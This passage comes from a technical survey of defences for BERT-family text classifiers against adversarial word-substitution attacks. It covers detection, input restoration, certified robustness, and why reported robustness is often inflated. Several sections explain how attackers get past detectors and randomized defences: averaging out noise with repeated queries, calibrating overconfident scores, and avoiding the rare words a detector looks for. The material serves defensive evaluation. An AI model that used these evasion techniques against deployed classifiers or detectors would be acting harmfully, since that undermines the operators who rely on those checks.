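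where $H$ is a random half of the space that contains $z$, and $P(H)$ is the share of training texts in that half. Suppose five training texts have a single feature with values 1 to 5, and the software cuts the line at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. A new text at 3 shares its side with four, three, three and four of the training texts, so its depth is 0.7. A new text at 6 shares its side with four, three, two and one, so its depth is 0.5. Low depth suggests an attack. LAROUSSE uses 10,000 random directions and doesn't have to estimate or invert a covariance matrix.

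Colombo and colleagues also built a larger benchmark, STAKEOUT, which covers nine attacks on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for SST-2, AG News and IMDB. The attacks are TextFooler, TF-adjusted, PWWS, BAE, TextBugger, DeepWordBug, an improved genetic attack, and attacks by Kuleshov and colleagues and by Pruthi and colleagues. They measured the false-positive rate when detectors catch 90% of attacks, so lower figures are better.

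| Detection score | Calculated from | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | The text | 58.4% | 56.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Last hidden layer | 49.7% | 44.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Final label scores | 32.3% | 31.9% |
| Halfspace-mass depth | Last hidden layer | 32.1% | 29.0% |
| Halfspace-mass depth | Final label scores | 35.8% | 32.1% |

Even the best detector flagged nearly 30% of unaltered texts on average. On SST-2, the false-positive rate ranged from under 10% for TF-adjusted to over 70% for Pruthi and colleagues' attack. On IMDB, using different unaltered texts changed the rate by more than 30 percentage points for some attacks.

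LAROUSSE's advantage over Mahalanobis distance almost disappears on BERT when that distance is computed from the final label scores. Colombo and colleagues also describe their Mahalanobis detector as using the ordinary mean and covariance, without RDE's two corrections, so the comparison doesn't show that LAROUSSE is better than RDE.

### Changing the text and checking the answer again

The classifier's label for an attacked text often depends on a particular combination of substituted words, which random changes can break up. Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, tested this by hiding 40% of the words in AG News items that TextFooler had altered. The classifier's answer became correct for about half of these items, while its accuracy on unaltered items stayed above 90%.

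RS&V uses random synonyms instead of blanks, which preserves more of the meaning. It makes 25 copies of a text and replaces 60% of the words in each (80% for IMDB reviews), leaving the most common words unchanged. It then adds up the classifier's scores across the copies. If the label with the highest total differs from the classifier's label for the original input, RS&V flags the text and returns the new label as a correction. RS&V provides no proof of robustness, unlike SAFER, which makes similar random swaps but needs thousands of copies for a certificate.

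On IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool an undefended BERT classifier, RS&V raised accuracy from 9.5% to 89.1%, and FGWS raised it to 83.0%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 92.1% with RS&V and 91.9% without it. Wang and colleagues report F1 scores, not detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate, so their results don't fit into the benchmark tables above. RS&V has no adjustable threshold because it flags a text only when the two labels disagree.

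*Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) presents MLMD, a method that masks each word in turn and uses the language model RoBERTa to suggest three replacements. RoBERTa was trained on ordinary text, so it tends to replace an attacker's odd word with a more usual one. The detection score is the share of refilled texts that keep the classifier's original label. A 40-word news item has 120 refilled versions. If 118 of them keep the label, the score is 0.98, and if only 84 do, it is 0.70. With a threshold of 0.9, MLMD would flag the item only in the second case.

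Zhang and colleagues tested MLMD on equal numbers of unaltered and attacked texts. For BERT on AG News, it correctly classified 98.3% of texts as clean or attacked when the attack was TextFooler, and 93.8% when it was DeepWordBug, which misspells words. The best result on SST-2 was 90.1%. Most of the accuracy comes from masking, since leaving the gaps empty lowered it only from 98.3% to 96.1% on AG News under TextFooler.

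### Correcting spelling and replacing suspect words

Restoration is simplest when the attacker has misspelt words. In 2019, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton placed a word-recognition model in front of the classifier. The model represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and the letters between them, ignoring their order. It then predicts the intended word from this representation and the surrounding words. "Foolish" and "fooilsh" have identical representations, so swapping letters inside a word has no effect. Other errors, such as the missing letter in "folish", change the representation, and the model is trained on artificially misspelt text to correct them.

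As Mosca and colleagues note, spelling correction doesn't help against word swaps. "Tough trash" contains no mistake to correct.

DISP, another 2019 method, can handle both kinds of attack. It uses two models built on BERT. The first flags tokens that an attacker appears to have changed. The second estimates the embedding of the original word from the context, and DISP substitutes a real word with a similar embedding. Both models need training, and the first needs examples of altered text. Shen and colleagues observe that DISP finds misspellings easily but has more trouble with synonyms, which look like ordinary words.

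On the attacked sentence about the romantic comedy, DISP changed "a impertinent" to "the little" and left "odoriferous" alone. The result didn't match the original and wasn't good English, but RoBERTa labelled it positive with 79.3% confidence, so restoration can succeed without recovering the original words. When Mozes and colleagues tested DISP on IMDB reviews attacked with PWWS, it raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 41.0% to 68.7%, about seven points below FGWS. It detected 66.2% of the attacks, with a false-positive rate of 9.4%.

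### Refilling masks and denoising hidden states

DISP fails if it misses the altered words. Mask-and-fill purification, used by MaskPure and self-denoised smoothing, doesn't need to find them. It masks random words in several copies of the text, fills them back in, and combines the classifier's predictions. MLMD uses nearly the same steps but measures how often the label changes instead of returning a combined label.

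Random masking rarely hides every word the attacker changed. If the software masks 30% of the words and the attacker has changed three, it masks all three in only about 3% of copies ($0.3^3$). But it masks at least one in about 66% of copies ($1 - 0.7^3$), which can be enough to stop the attack, as it was when the software hid "tough" or "silly".

DiffuseDef, a 2024 method, repairs the classifier's hidden states (its internal representation of the text) instead of the words. It borrows from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in small steps. Developers add random noise to the hidden states of training texts and train an extra layer to predict that noise.

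1. The encoder, the main part of the network, converts the text into hidden states.
2. The software makes several copies of these states and adds different random noise to each.
3. The extra layer removes noise from each copy over several steps, which should also remove some of the attack's effect.
4. The software averages the copies, and the final layer of the classifier assigns a label.

The encoder takes the most compute, and it runs only once. However, DiffuseDef adds a layer inside the classifier and trains the encoder adversarially, so an operator can't just place it in front of a finished model. Few researchers have used diffusion to defend text classifiers. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, found only three such defences, compared with 18 papers on diffusion-based attacks against image classifiers.

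### Asking a large language model to rewrite the text

A large language model can look for misspellings, odd synonyms and inserted phrases together, without separate training for each. *ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) prompts DeepSeek-Reasoner to check a text for unusual characters, words and sentence structure, and for shifts in meaning. The model classifies the text as attacked or not, writes a cleaned version and explains its changes.

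Guan and colleagues tested the system with GPT-3.5-turbo as the classifier against PromptAttack, which uses a language model to write the altered texts. The table shows the attack's success rate on texts that GPT-3.5-turbo classified correctly before they were altered.

| Dataset | Without rewriting | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 56.00% | 40.89% |
| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | 34.30% | 13.18% |
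| QQP (whether two questions match) | 21.50% | 18.57% |
| IMDB | 38.71% | 30.11% |

A stronger version of the attack succeeded on 75.23% of the SST-2 sentences without rewriting and on 48.61% with it. Rewriting helped in every case, but many attacks still worked.

Some repairs are uncontroversial, such as changing "gurl" to "girl". Others rely heavily on guessing the author's opinion. One mostly favourable film review ended with "I hate the movie", and DeepSeek-Reasoner changed "hate" to "love". This was correct because the attack had inserted "hate". But a real reviewer might praise the acting and still hate the film, and the same repair would reverse their verdict. The reported success rates cover only attacked texts, so they don't measure how often rewriting distorts an unattacked one.

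The explanations may still help an operator check the system's decisions. Two people judged 40 successful repairs, and for 72.5% of the repairs, at least one of them said they would trust the system on similar inputs. The figure was 42.5% for explanations written without step-by-step reasoning.

### What the operator gains and pays

None of these detectors requires retraining the classifier, but they need different kinds of access to it. MLMD needs only the labels it predicts, while FGWS, WDR and RS&V also need its confidence scores. RDE needs its hidden features, which commercial services rarely provide.

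Detection also tells the operator that somebody may be attacking the system. Yoo and colleagues give the example of a company that analyses reviews to learn what its customers think. If an attacked review came from an attacker and not a customer, labelling it correctly doesn't help the company, and it is better to discard it.

The methods differ widely in how much computation they need. The table shows how many times each method must run the classifier to check a 215-word IMDB review, including the run that produces the original label.

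| Method | Classifier runs | Attacked texts needed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| RDE and LAROUSSE | 1 | None |
| FGWS | 2 | To tune the frequency limit |
| RS&V | 26 | To choose the settings |
| WDR | 216 | To train the detector |
| MLMD | 646 | To set the threshold |

MLMD also needs RoBERTa to fill 215 gaps. As with randomized smoothing, the runs can take place in parallel.

False alarms can be a bigger problem than the extra computation. If attackers have altered 100 of 10,000 incoming reviews, a detector that catches 97% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 10% will flag 97 attacked reviews and 990 honest ones, so about 91% of its flags will be wrong. Rejecting every flagged review would discard the honest ones too, while checking all the flagged reviews by hand would take up much of the time the classifier was supposed to save.

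A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. FGWS caught 33.6% to 90.0% of attacks on IMDB reviews and 31.7% to 67.2% on SST-2, depending on the attack and whether the false-positive rate was 1% or 5%.

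## What makes a defence look stronger than it is?

Most attacks on text classifiers use small changes in the classifier's scores to guide their search. TextFooler, for example, uses them to rank words and choose synonyms, and it leaves a word unchanged if no synonym lowers the score for the correct label. A defence that makes the scores useless as a guide can therefore defeat the attack without removing any of the classifier's errors. Accuracy under attack goes up, but robust accuracy stays the same, and an attacker who finds another way to search will find the same errors.

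Researchers working on images ran into this problem first. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, examined nine uncertified defences from a single conference. Seven relied on making gradients uninformative, and the paper presented attacks that got around this.

### Votes hide small changes

SAFER and RanMASK classify many altered copies of a text, then either count the copies' labels as votes or average their scores. The two methods usually give the same label, but the average reveals more to an attacker. Suppose all 100 copies of a news item get the label "sport", with an average score of 0.93. Replacing a word with a synonym lowers the average to 0.90, but every copy still gets the label "sport". An attacker who sees the average knows that the swap helped, while one who sees only the votes gets 100 out of 100 both times and has no reason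 to keep it.

Li and colleagues measured the difference in their 2021 experiments with BERT on AG News. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attacker sees averaged scores | Attacker sees votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | Not applicable |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words masked | 94.5% | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words masked | 91.7% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

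RanMASK with 5% masking is the clearest case. It hides about two words of a 44-word news item, which is far too few for a certificate, and with averaged scores it is barely better than no defence. Returning votes instead adds 47 points because the masked copies are so similar that they nearly all get the same label, whatever the attacker tries. With 90% masking, voting adds only 10 points because the copies often disagree, so the vote shares shift as the text changes and the attack can use those shifts as a guide.

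Hiding the scores makes an attack harder in practice, so Li and colleagues expect voting to be useful. But they recommend averaged scores for experiments, because researchers had no effective attack on votes at the time. Voting may also stop protecting the classifier if an attacker obtains a copy of it and computes the averages directly.

### Extreme confidence hides them too

A classifier computes a raw score $l_c$ for each label $c$, and softmax turns these scores into confidences. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a number $T$, called the temperature, before this step:

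$$P(c \mid x; T) = \frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}$$

Scaling by a positive temperature never changes which score is highest, so it never changes the prediction, but it can hide the effect of a word swap on confidence. Suppose a review has raw scores of 4 for "negative" and 0 for "positive", and swapping in a synonym lowers the 4 to 3. At $T = 1$, confidence in "negative" falls from 0.982 to 0.953. At $T = 0.1$, it is within a trillionth of 1 before and after the swap, and software that keeps about seven digits will record exactly 1 both times.

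A model is miscalibrated when its confidence doesn't match how often it is right, and extreme miscalibration can make it look more robust than it is. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) deliberately miscalibrated a classifier built on DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. They lowered its temperature until its average confidence on short film reviews was 99.98%. Its accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 17.82% to 54.35%, although all its predictions were the same as before. On AG News, the same change raised accuracy under attack from 31.63% to 84.79%.

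They then removed the apparent robustness by calibrating the classifier, which means choosing the temperature at which its confidences best fit the true labels of some ordinary reviews. They ran TextFooler on the rescaled scores and gave the resulting texts to the original, overconfident classifier, whose accuracy fell back to 17.82%.

Overconfidence disrupted TextFooler from its first step, in which it ranks the words. Its rankings for the ordinary classifier and the overconfident one had a correlation of only 0.29. Rounding probably caused the difference. With two labels, confidence always rises with the gap between the raw scores, so TextFooler would rank the words in the same order at any temperature if the arithmetic were exact.

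Developers can also create this illusion by accident. Raina and colleagues identified gradient normalisation, which rescales every training update to the same length, as one cause. DDi-AT, an adversarial training method from work on images, includes this step. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler on the film reviews.

| Training | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.82% | 17.80% |
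| Ordinary, with gradient normalisation | 47.22% | 18.79% |
| DDi-AT | 56.54% | 18.36% |
| PGD, with gradient normalisation | 58.02% | 17.73% |
| PGD | 19.92% | 19.90% |
| FreeLB | 19.51% | 19.50% |
| Data augmentation with misspelt texts | 22.36% | 22.36% |

The large gains all vanish after calibration. The small gains from standard PGD, FreeLB and data augmentation survive, so miscalibration doesn't explain them.

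### Raising the temperature during training

Raina and colleagues also used temperature to produce gains that calibration didn't remove. They divided the raw scores by 200 during training, which brought the confidences for different labels close together. The network could then reduce its loss only by pushing the raw scores much further apart.

They compared this with ordinary training, and in both cases used gradient normalisation and calibrated the classifier before the attack. Accuracy rose from 18.79% to 26.83% under TextFooler, from 21.11% to 35.18% under DeepWordBug and from 32.40% to 35.83% under BAE. Clean accuracy fell from 88.56% to 87.55%. The TextFooler result varied by several points between training runs, but the method also helped when they combined it with PGD, FreeLB and ASCC.

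Raina and colleagues suggest that the wider gap between the scores makes it harder for an attack to change the label, but they leave a rigorous explanation to future work. The wider gap can't be the whole explanation, because a network that simply multiplied its scores by 200 would also multiply the effect of every word swap by 200.

### Random noise misleads the search

Random changes can obstruct an attack even when the classifier returns its scores. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdvFooler, a defence that adds a little noise to the hidden layers of an already trained classifier each time a text arrives. The importance of each word then appears to change between queries, so the attack often starts with the wrong words. On AG News, BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 36.8% to 50.1%, while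 clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points.

An attacker can average out AdvFooler's noise by repeating each query. Suppose deleting a word lowers the score by 0.04 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10. A single measurement is too noisy to show the drop reliably, but the average of 100 measurements has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker would recover roughly the same importance scores as without the defence, but they did not test AdvFooler against one.

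Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* that the robustness of random masking came largely from obstructing the attack. Their own defence, RSMI, adds noise to the hidden layers and masks some of the words that most influence the answer. For comparison, they tested a classifier that masked random words and averaged its scores over several masked copies of the text. With two words masked in each copy, the attack's success rate rose from 76.57% with one copy to 96.27% with 50, presumably because averaging gave the attacker steadier scores. If masking had removed the classifier's errors, using more copies should not have made it easier to attack.

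Moon and colleagues averaged RSMI's scores in their main tests instead of counting votes, because voting can obstruct the attack's search and make the defence look stronger. On AG News, RSMI with averaging raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 23.9% to 74.1%, and voting would have raised it to 86.1%. Some of the gain with averaging may still come from obstruction. RSMI uses random noise and masks, and Moon and colleagues credit part of its success to making the best direction of attack harder to estimate.

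### When the attacker knows about the detector

A detector can look stronger than it is if the test attack isn't designed to evade it. Wang and colleagues tested their own random-synonym detector, RS&V, and FGWS, which replaces rare words with common ones. They compared attackers who didn't know about the detector with attackers who could query the classifier and detector together. The table shows how often a convolutional network labelled AG News articles correctly after each detector's corrections.

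| Attack | No detector | FGWS, attacker unaware | FGWS, attacker aware | RS&V, attacker unaware | RS&V, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 43.6% | 76.2% | 48.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| PWWS | 37.1% | 75.8% | 45.4% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| Particle swarm | 36.4% | 76.2% | 42.7% | 86.8% | 84.8% |
| TextFooler | 24.8% or 34.8% | 77.5% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| HLA, which uses only labels | 41.9% | 80.0% | 50.9% | 88.1% | 89.4% |

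(Wang and colleagues give two different figures for TextFooler without a detector, one of which is probably a misprint.)

Excluding TextFooler, FGWS added 33 to 40 points against an attacker unaware of it but only 5 to 9 against one who knew about it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the informed attacker avoided rare words. FGWS relies on the tendency of existing attacks to use rare words, and an attacker can easily change that.

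RS&V lost at most 3.7 points, but this result is weaker evidence than it seems. Wang and colleagues think RS&V held up because its random choices make good replacements harder to find, which is again a form of obstruction. The HLA attack did slightly worse when it took RS&V into account. The difference is small enough to be chance, but an attacker who knows about a detector can always ignore it, so a good search should do at least as well with this knowledge as without it. The test didn't include an attacker who repeats queries to average out the randomness.

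Zhang and colleagues argue that their detector, MLMD, would make an informed attack difficult or impossible. The attacker would need a text that fools the classifier and keeps its wrong label when a language model refills the masked words. They note that the difficulty depends on how well the language model has learned what ordinary text looks like. An attacker may instead target the detector, and *RedHerring Attack* (2025) tests the reliability of three detectors this way.

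### Why a valid certificate avoids the problem

A certificate doesn't depend on any particular attack failing. Interval bounds cover every permitted variant, including those no attack would find, and they hold even if the attacker knows every parameter. Obstructing an attack can raise accuracy under attack, but it doesn't change certified accuracy.

Making a classifier's confidence extreme by rescaling its raw scores doesn't inflate its certified robustness. LipsLev's certified radius is the classifier's margin divided by the most that one edit can change that margin. Dividing all the raw scores by a temperature of 10 divides both numbers by 10, so a margin of 6.0 and a limit of 2.4 become 0.60 and 0.24, and the ratio is still 2.5. Randomized smoothing counts the labels that the classifier gives to altered copies of the input, and temperature doesn't change those labels. Returning votes hides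 useful information from an attacker, but the proof doesn't depend on hiding it.

A robustness proof has to cover the changes that an attacker can make. RSMI's proof shows that its answer stays the same within a certain distance of a text's embeddings. Moon and colleagues point out that an edited text isn't guaranteed to stay within that distance, so the proof doesn't support the 74.1% figure. Even when a certificate is valid, a classifier's accuracy under attack can be inflated on texts that the certificate doesn't cover. SAFER's 78.6% came from an attack that used a different synonym list.

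### What a fair test needs

The following checks would have exposed most of the false gains above.

- Give the attack raw or averaged scores, even if the finished product will return only labels.
- Calibrate the classifier before attacking it. Raina and colleagues treat this as a minimum, and it requires only ordinary labelled texts. It didn't work on a classifier they had made extremely underconfident, so they searched for the temperature that made the attack most successful. This takes longer but lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 20.98% to 17.82%, the same as for the ordinary classifier.
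- Attack the whole system, including any detector. If the system is random, let the attacker repeat queries, which may require a higher limit than the 50 per word that Li and colleagues allowed. Then run each successful text again, because it may have worked only once. Moon and colleagues found that RSMI correctly classified most such texts on later runs.
- Compare attackers with different kinds of access. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes it as a strong sign of obstruction when black-box attacks succeed and white-box attacks fail. Reusing texts that fooled another model is not enough. When Raina and colleagues did this, DDi-AT still scored 52.47%, compared with 18.36% after calibration.
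- When testing a detector, edit the innocent texts as well. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, studied detectors of AI-written text, which researchers often test by altering only the machine-written examples. Inserting invisible characters seemed to improve some detectors' performance, but when human writing contained the same characters, detectors flagged up to 98% of it as machine-written.

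A defence can pass checks for gradient obfuscation and still owe its results to obstructing the attack's search rather than to robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* about five warning signs that image researchers had begun to treat as conclusive. If the threat model allows few enough variants of an input, researchers can settle the matter by checking them all, as Huang and colleagues did for keyboard typos.

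## Which trained and certified defences do best under the same attacks?

Two benchmarks, by Li and colleagues (2021) and by Wang and Lin (2025) in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, each run many defences against the same attacks, which allows a fairer ranking than figures from separate papers. Their results for adversarial training differ sharply. Only the 2021 benchmark includes certified defences, and neither includes a method that detects or repairs attacked inputs.

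### The rules of the 2021 benchmark

Li and colleagues tested eleven defences on BERT, using AG News items, which average 44 words, and IMDB reviews, which average 208. The attacks were TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. The benchmark limited substitutes, queries and changed words (at most 30% of a news item or 10% of a review), and the altered text had to keep a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original. The team set the limits on substitutes and changed words by loosening them on an undefended BERT until further loosening hardly helped the attacks. They left out genetic attacks, which were slow and did badly within the query limit.

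No defender could see the attacker's synonym list. Defences that combine results from many altered copies of a text used 100 copies on AG News and 16 on IMDB, and had to return averaged scores instead of votes. The benchmark included two certified defences, SAFER and RanMASK, but measured their accuracy under attack, not the share of texts they could certify. Each attack ran on 1,000 randomly chosen texts, so a figure near 40% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

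MixADA trains on blends of training examples as well as the usual attacked texts. InfoBERT combines adversarial training with loss terms that limit how much of the input the network's representation retains. FreeLB++, the team's own version of FreeLB, removes the limit on perturbation size and uses more search steps. The table gives the results on AG News.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
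|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| Data augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% |
| MixADA | 94.3% | 37.5% | 36.4% | 39.1% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% |
| TAVAT | 94.8% | 31.0% | 34.2% | 45.0% |
| InfoBERT | 95.1% | 31.8% | 36.3% | 42.4% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 28.2% | 42.4% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 37.0% | 32.7% |
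| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |

FreeLB++ leads by about 13 points under TextFooler and 11 under TextBugger, and it shares the highest clean accuracy. Data augmentation comes second under TextFooler, but it has an advantage because the defender has to know which attacks to expect to generate the training examples. Under BERT-Attack, whose replacements come from a language model, FreeLB++ falls to seventh and RanMASK is clearly ahead. RanMASK's proof doesn't depend on what the attacker writes, and this seems to help in practice too, though the method lowers clean accuracy by about 3 points.

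The order changes on IMDB.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Data augmentation | 91.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| MixADA | 91.9% | 19.0% | 11.5% | 7.6% |
| PGD | 93.2% | 26.0% | 18.9% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 93.0% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| TAVAT | 93.0% | 28.2% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| InfoBERT | 92.0% | 19.2% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
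| DNE | 90.4% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | 87.8% | 19.4% | 14.1% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 91.5% | 39.5% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 92.3% | 22.0% | 18.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++ comes first under all three attacks, with SAFER close behind and nearly tied under BERT-Attack. SAFER beats RanMASK by 17.5 points under TextFooler here, after trailing it by 6 on AG News. Part of the reason may be that RanMASK used lighter masking. Its clean accuracy is slightly above that of the undefended classifier, whereas heavy masking lowered accuracy by nearly 7 points on IMDB in the CERT-ED tests. SAFER's figure may also be slightly too high, because an average over 16 random copies is about 2.5 times as noisy as one over 100, and noise in the scores can misdirect an attack's search. TextFooler sent SAFER an average of 1,702 queries per review, compared with 488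 for the undefended classifier.

Li and colleagues designed FreeLB++ and chose its number of steps for each dataset (30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB), but took the settings for other defences from the original papers. These settings can affect the ranking. PGD scored only 24.8% under TextFooler in the AG News table, but 45.2% without its limit on perturbation size, which would have put it second. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that a long, unrestricted search during training helps than that FreeLB++ is better than similar methods.

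### The 2025 benchmark

Wang and Lin restricted their comparison to defences that need no synonym list and work with any network design. They tested three kinds of embedding-based adversarial training (PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT) and several methods that change the training loss without attacking anything:

- **Label smoothing** trains the classifier towards softer targets, such as 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. The benchmark includes a standard and an adversarial version.
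- **Flooding** stops the training loss from falling below a preset level, which is meant to prevent overconfidence.
- **Temperature scaling** is the method of Raina and colleagues, here with a training temperature of 10.

Wang and Lin added their own variant of temperature scaling, in which the temperature depends on the entropy $H(p)$ of the classifier's confidences:

$$T = 10 + 0.5\,H(p)$$

With two labels, entropy is at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the temperature only varies between 10 and 10.35. The variant still did slightly better than a fixed temperature in all 32 two-label comparisons, which is surprising for such a small adjustment.

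The datasets were two sets of single-sentence film reviews (SST-2 and MR), a paraphrase test (MRPC), a science inference test (SciTail) and two sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions. The classifiers were BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3, a newer embedding model with 567 million parameters. TextFooler and TextBugger ran on every test text with the default settings of TextAttack, a widely used software library. TextFooler's defaults don't limit the share of words it can change.

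The next table shows BERT's accuracy under TextFooler. The last column gives Wang and Lin's measurements of RoBERTa's training time on SST-2, as a multiple of ordinary training time.

| Defence | SST-2, clean | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 6.6% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 44.5% | 1.0 |
| PGD | 92.6% | 8.7% | 12.9% | 9.9% | 50.2% | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 92.0% | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 47.0% | 2.6 |
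| TAVAT | 92.6% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 8.7% | 52.2% | 4.2 |
| Flooding | 89.8% | 11.6% | 5.4% | 7.5% | 49.6% | 1.2 |
| Label smoothing, standard | 91.8% | 12.3% | 13.6% | 6.3% | 48.0% | 1.1 |
| Label smoothing, adversarial | 91.2% | 15.5% | 11.1% | 6.0% | 50.8% | 1.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 91.7% | 41.6% | 35.3% | 41.6% | 52.0% | 1.1 |
| Entropy-based temperature scaling | 91.8% | 43.3% | 38.1% | 42.5% | 54.5% | 1.1 |

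Adversarial training helped little on the short reviews and sometimes lowered accuracy. PGD, for example, reduced DeBERTa's accuracy under attack on MR from 9.9% to 5.4%. Both kinds of temperature scaling appear to do far better on three of the four datasets, while adding almost no training time. Their advantage nearly disappears on the commonsense questions, where the attack did less damage. On one of the two sets, RoBERTa scored 58.0% undefended, 62.3% with TAVAT and 63.0% with entropy-based scaling.

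Training times also depend on the dataset. PGD took 4.1 times as long as ordinary training on one set of commonsense questions and 10.2 times as long on MRPC. FreeLB took between 2.2 and 3.1 times as long. Neither benchmark timed FreeLB++, but a 30-step search needs six times as many passes through the network as the five-step search timed here.

### How much of the temperature-scaling result is real?

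Training at a high temperature can make a classifier extremely overconfident in use, which causes attacks to miss its errors unless the attacker calibrates the scores first. Wang and Lin discuss this problem and say that temperature scaling counteracts it, but they do not describe rescaling the scores in their own attacks.

Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa at a temperature of 200. Its accuracy on short film reviews under the TextFooler attack was 56.6% with uncalibrated scores and 26.8% with calibrated ones.

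They also trained classifiers at a temperature of 10, the value used in the 2025 benchmark, and used two of the same datasets. Each cell below shows accuracy under TextFooler, first with ordinary training and then with training at a temperature of 10.

| Classifier and dataset | Wang and Lin, no rescaling described | Raina and colleagues, scores calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, MR | 3.9%, 35.3% | 21.0%, 25.9% |
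| RoBERTa, MR | 6.8%, 42.4% | 17.0%, 22.0% |
| DeBERTa, MR | 9.9%, 47.8% | 18.8%, 23.2% |
| DeBERTa, MRPC | 3.0%, 50.8% | 38.8%, 43.9% |

With calibrated scores, the gains shrink from between 31 and 48 points to about 5. The two sets of experiments evidently differed in other ways too, since the ordinarily trained classifiers had very different results even though both teams used TextAttack's defaults. Raina and colleagues also rescaled each training update to a fixed length. Even so, most of temperature scaling's lead in the 2025 benchmark is probably an artefact of the attack. The real gain also doesn't appear in every case. With the full AG News training set, raising the temperature from 1 to 20 lowered DeBERTa's calibrated accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%.

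The low scores for adversarial training are more trustworthy, because Raina and colleagues found that calibration hardly changed the results for ordinary PGD and FreeLB. Label smoothing also changes a classifier's confidence, so its smaller gains need the same check. FreeLB++ needs it too, because the 2021 paper by Li and colleagues describes no rescaling.

### Why the benchmarks disagree about adversarial training

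FreeLB added 12.5 points under TextFooler on AG News in the 2021 benchmark, but only 2 points on SST-2 in the 2025 benchmark. FreeLB++ added 32 points on AG News, but Wang and Lin didn't include it.

The 2025 experiments used adversarial training with five search steps of length 0.03, from a random start of size 0.05. The perturbation limit was 1, but the search could travel no further than about $0.05 + 5 \times 0.03 = 0.2$, so removing the limit, as FreeLB++ does, would have changed nothing. Thirty steps of the same length could reach 0.95. The results show that a short search gives little protection on these datasets, but not how well a longer one would work.

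The same five-step recipe works much better on some texts than on others, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation. Raina and colleagues used the recipe to train DeBERTa on three datasets and attacked the classifiers with TextFooler.

| Training | AG News | Short film reviews | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.6% | 17.8% | 5.8% |
| PGD | 45.9% | 19.9% | 4.9% |
| FreeLB | 44.1% | 19.5% | 4.9% |

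A news item has more words that point to its label than a short film review does, so an attacker usually has to change several of them, and a little extra resistance to each change adds up. But in the 2021 benchmark, BERT did worse on IMDB reviews than on AG News items, even though the reviews are almost five times as long. Li and colleagues think this is because a longer text gives the attacker more places to search.

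The attack limits probably contribute as well. A 30% limit would let an attacker change five words of a 19-word film review, whereas the default TextFooler can change nearly all of them. The 2021 team chose limits that barely hindered attacks on an undefended classifier. But an attacker has to change more words to fool a more robust classifier, so the same limit is more likely to stop the attack. This would make the defences in the 2021 benchmark look somewhat better than under default settings.

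The limit of 50 queries per word matters much less. It would allow about 950 queries for a 19-word review, and the default attack needed only 90 on average against the undefended BERT on SST-2.

### Newer comparisons

Wang, Lin and four colleagues tested another defence on eight datasets in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, again without attacking anything during training. Their method, PuRe, takes the vectors that the last layer produces for a text's tokens and removes the direction in which they are jointly largest. If $X$ holds one token vector per row and $v_1$ is that direction, written as a vector of length 1, the new vectors are

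$$X - (Xv_1)v_1^T$$

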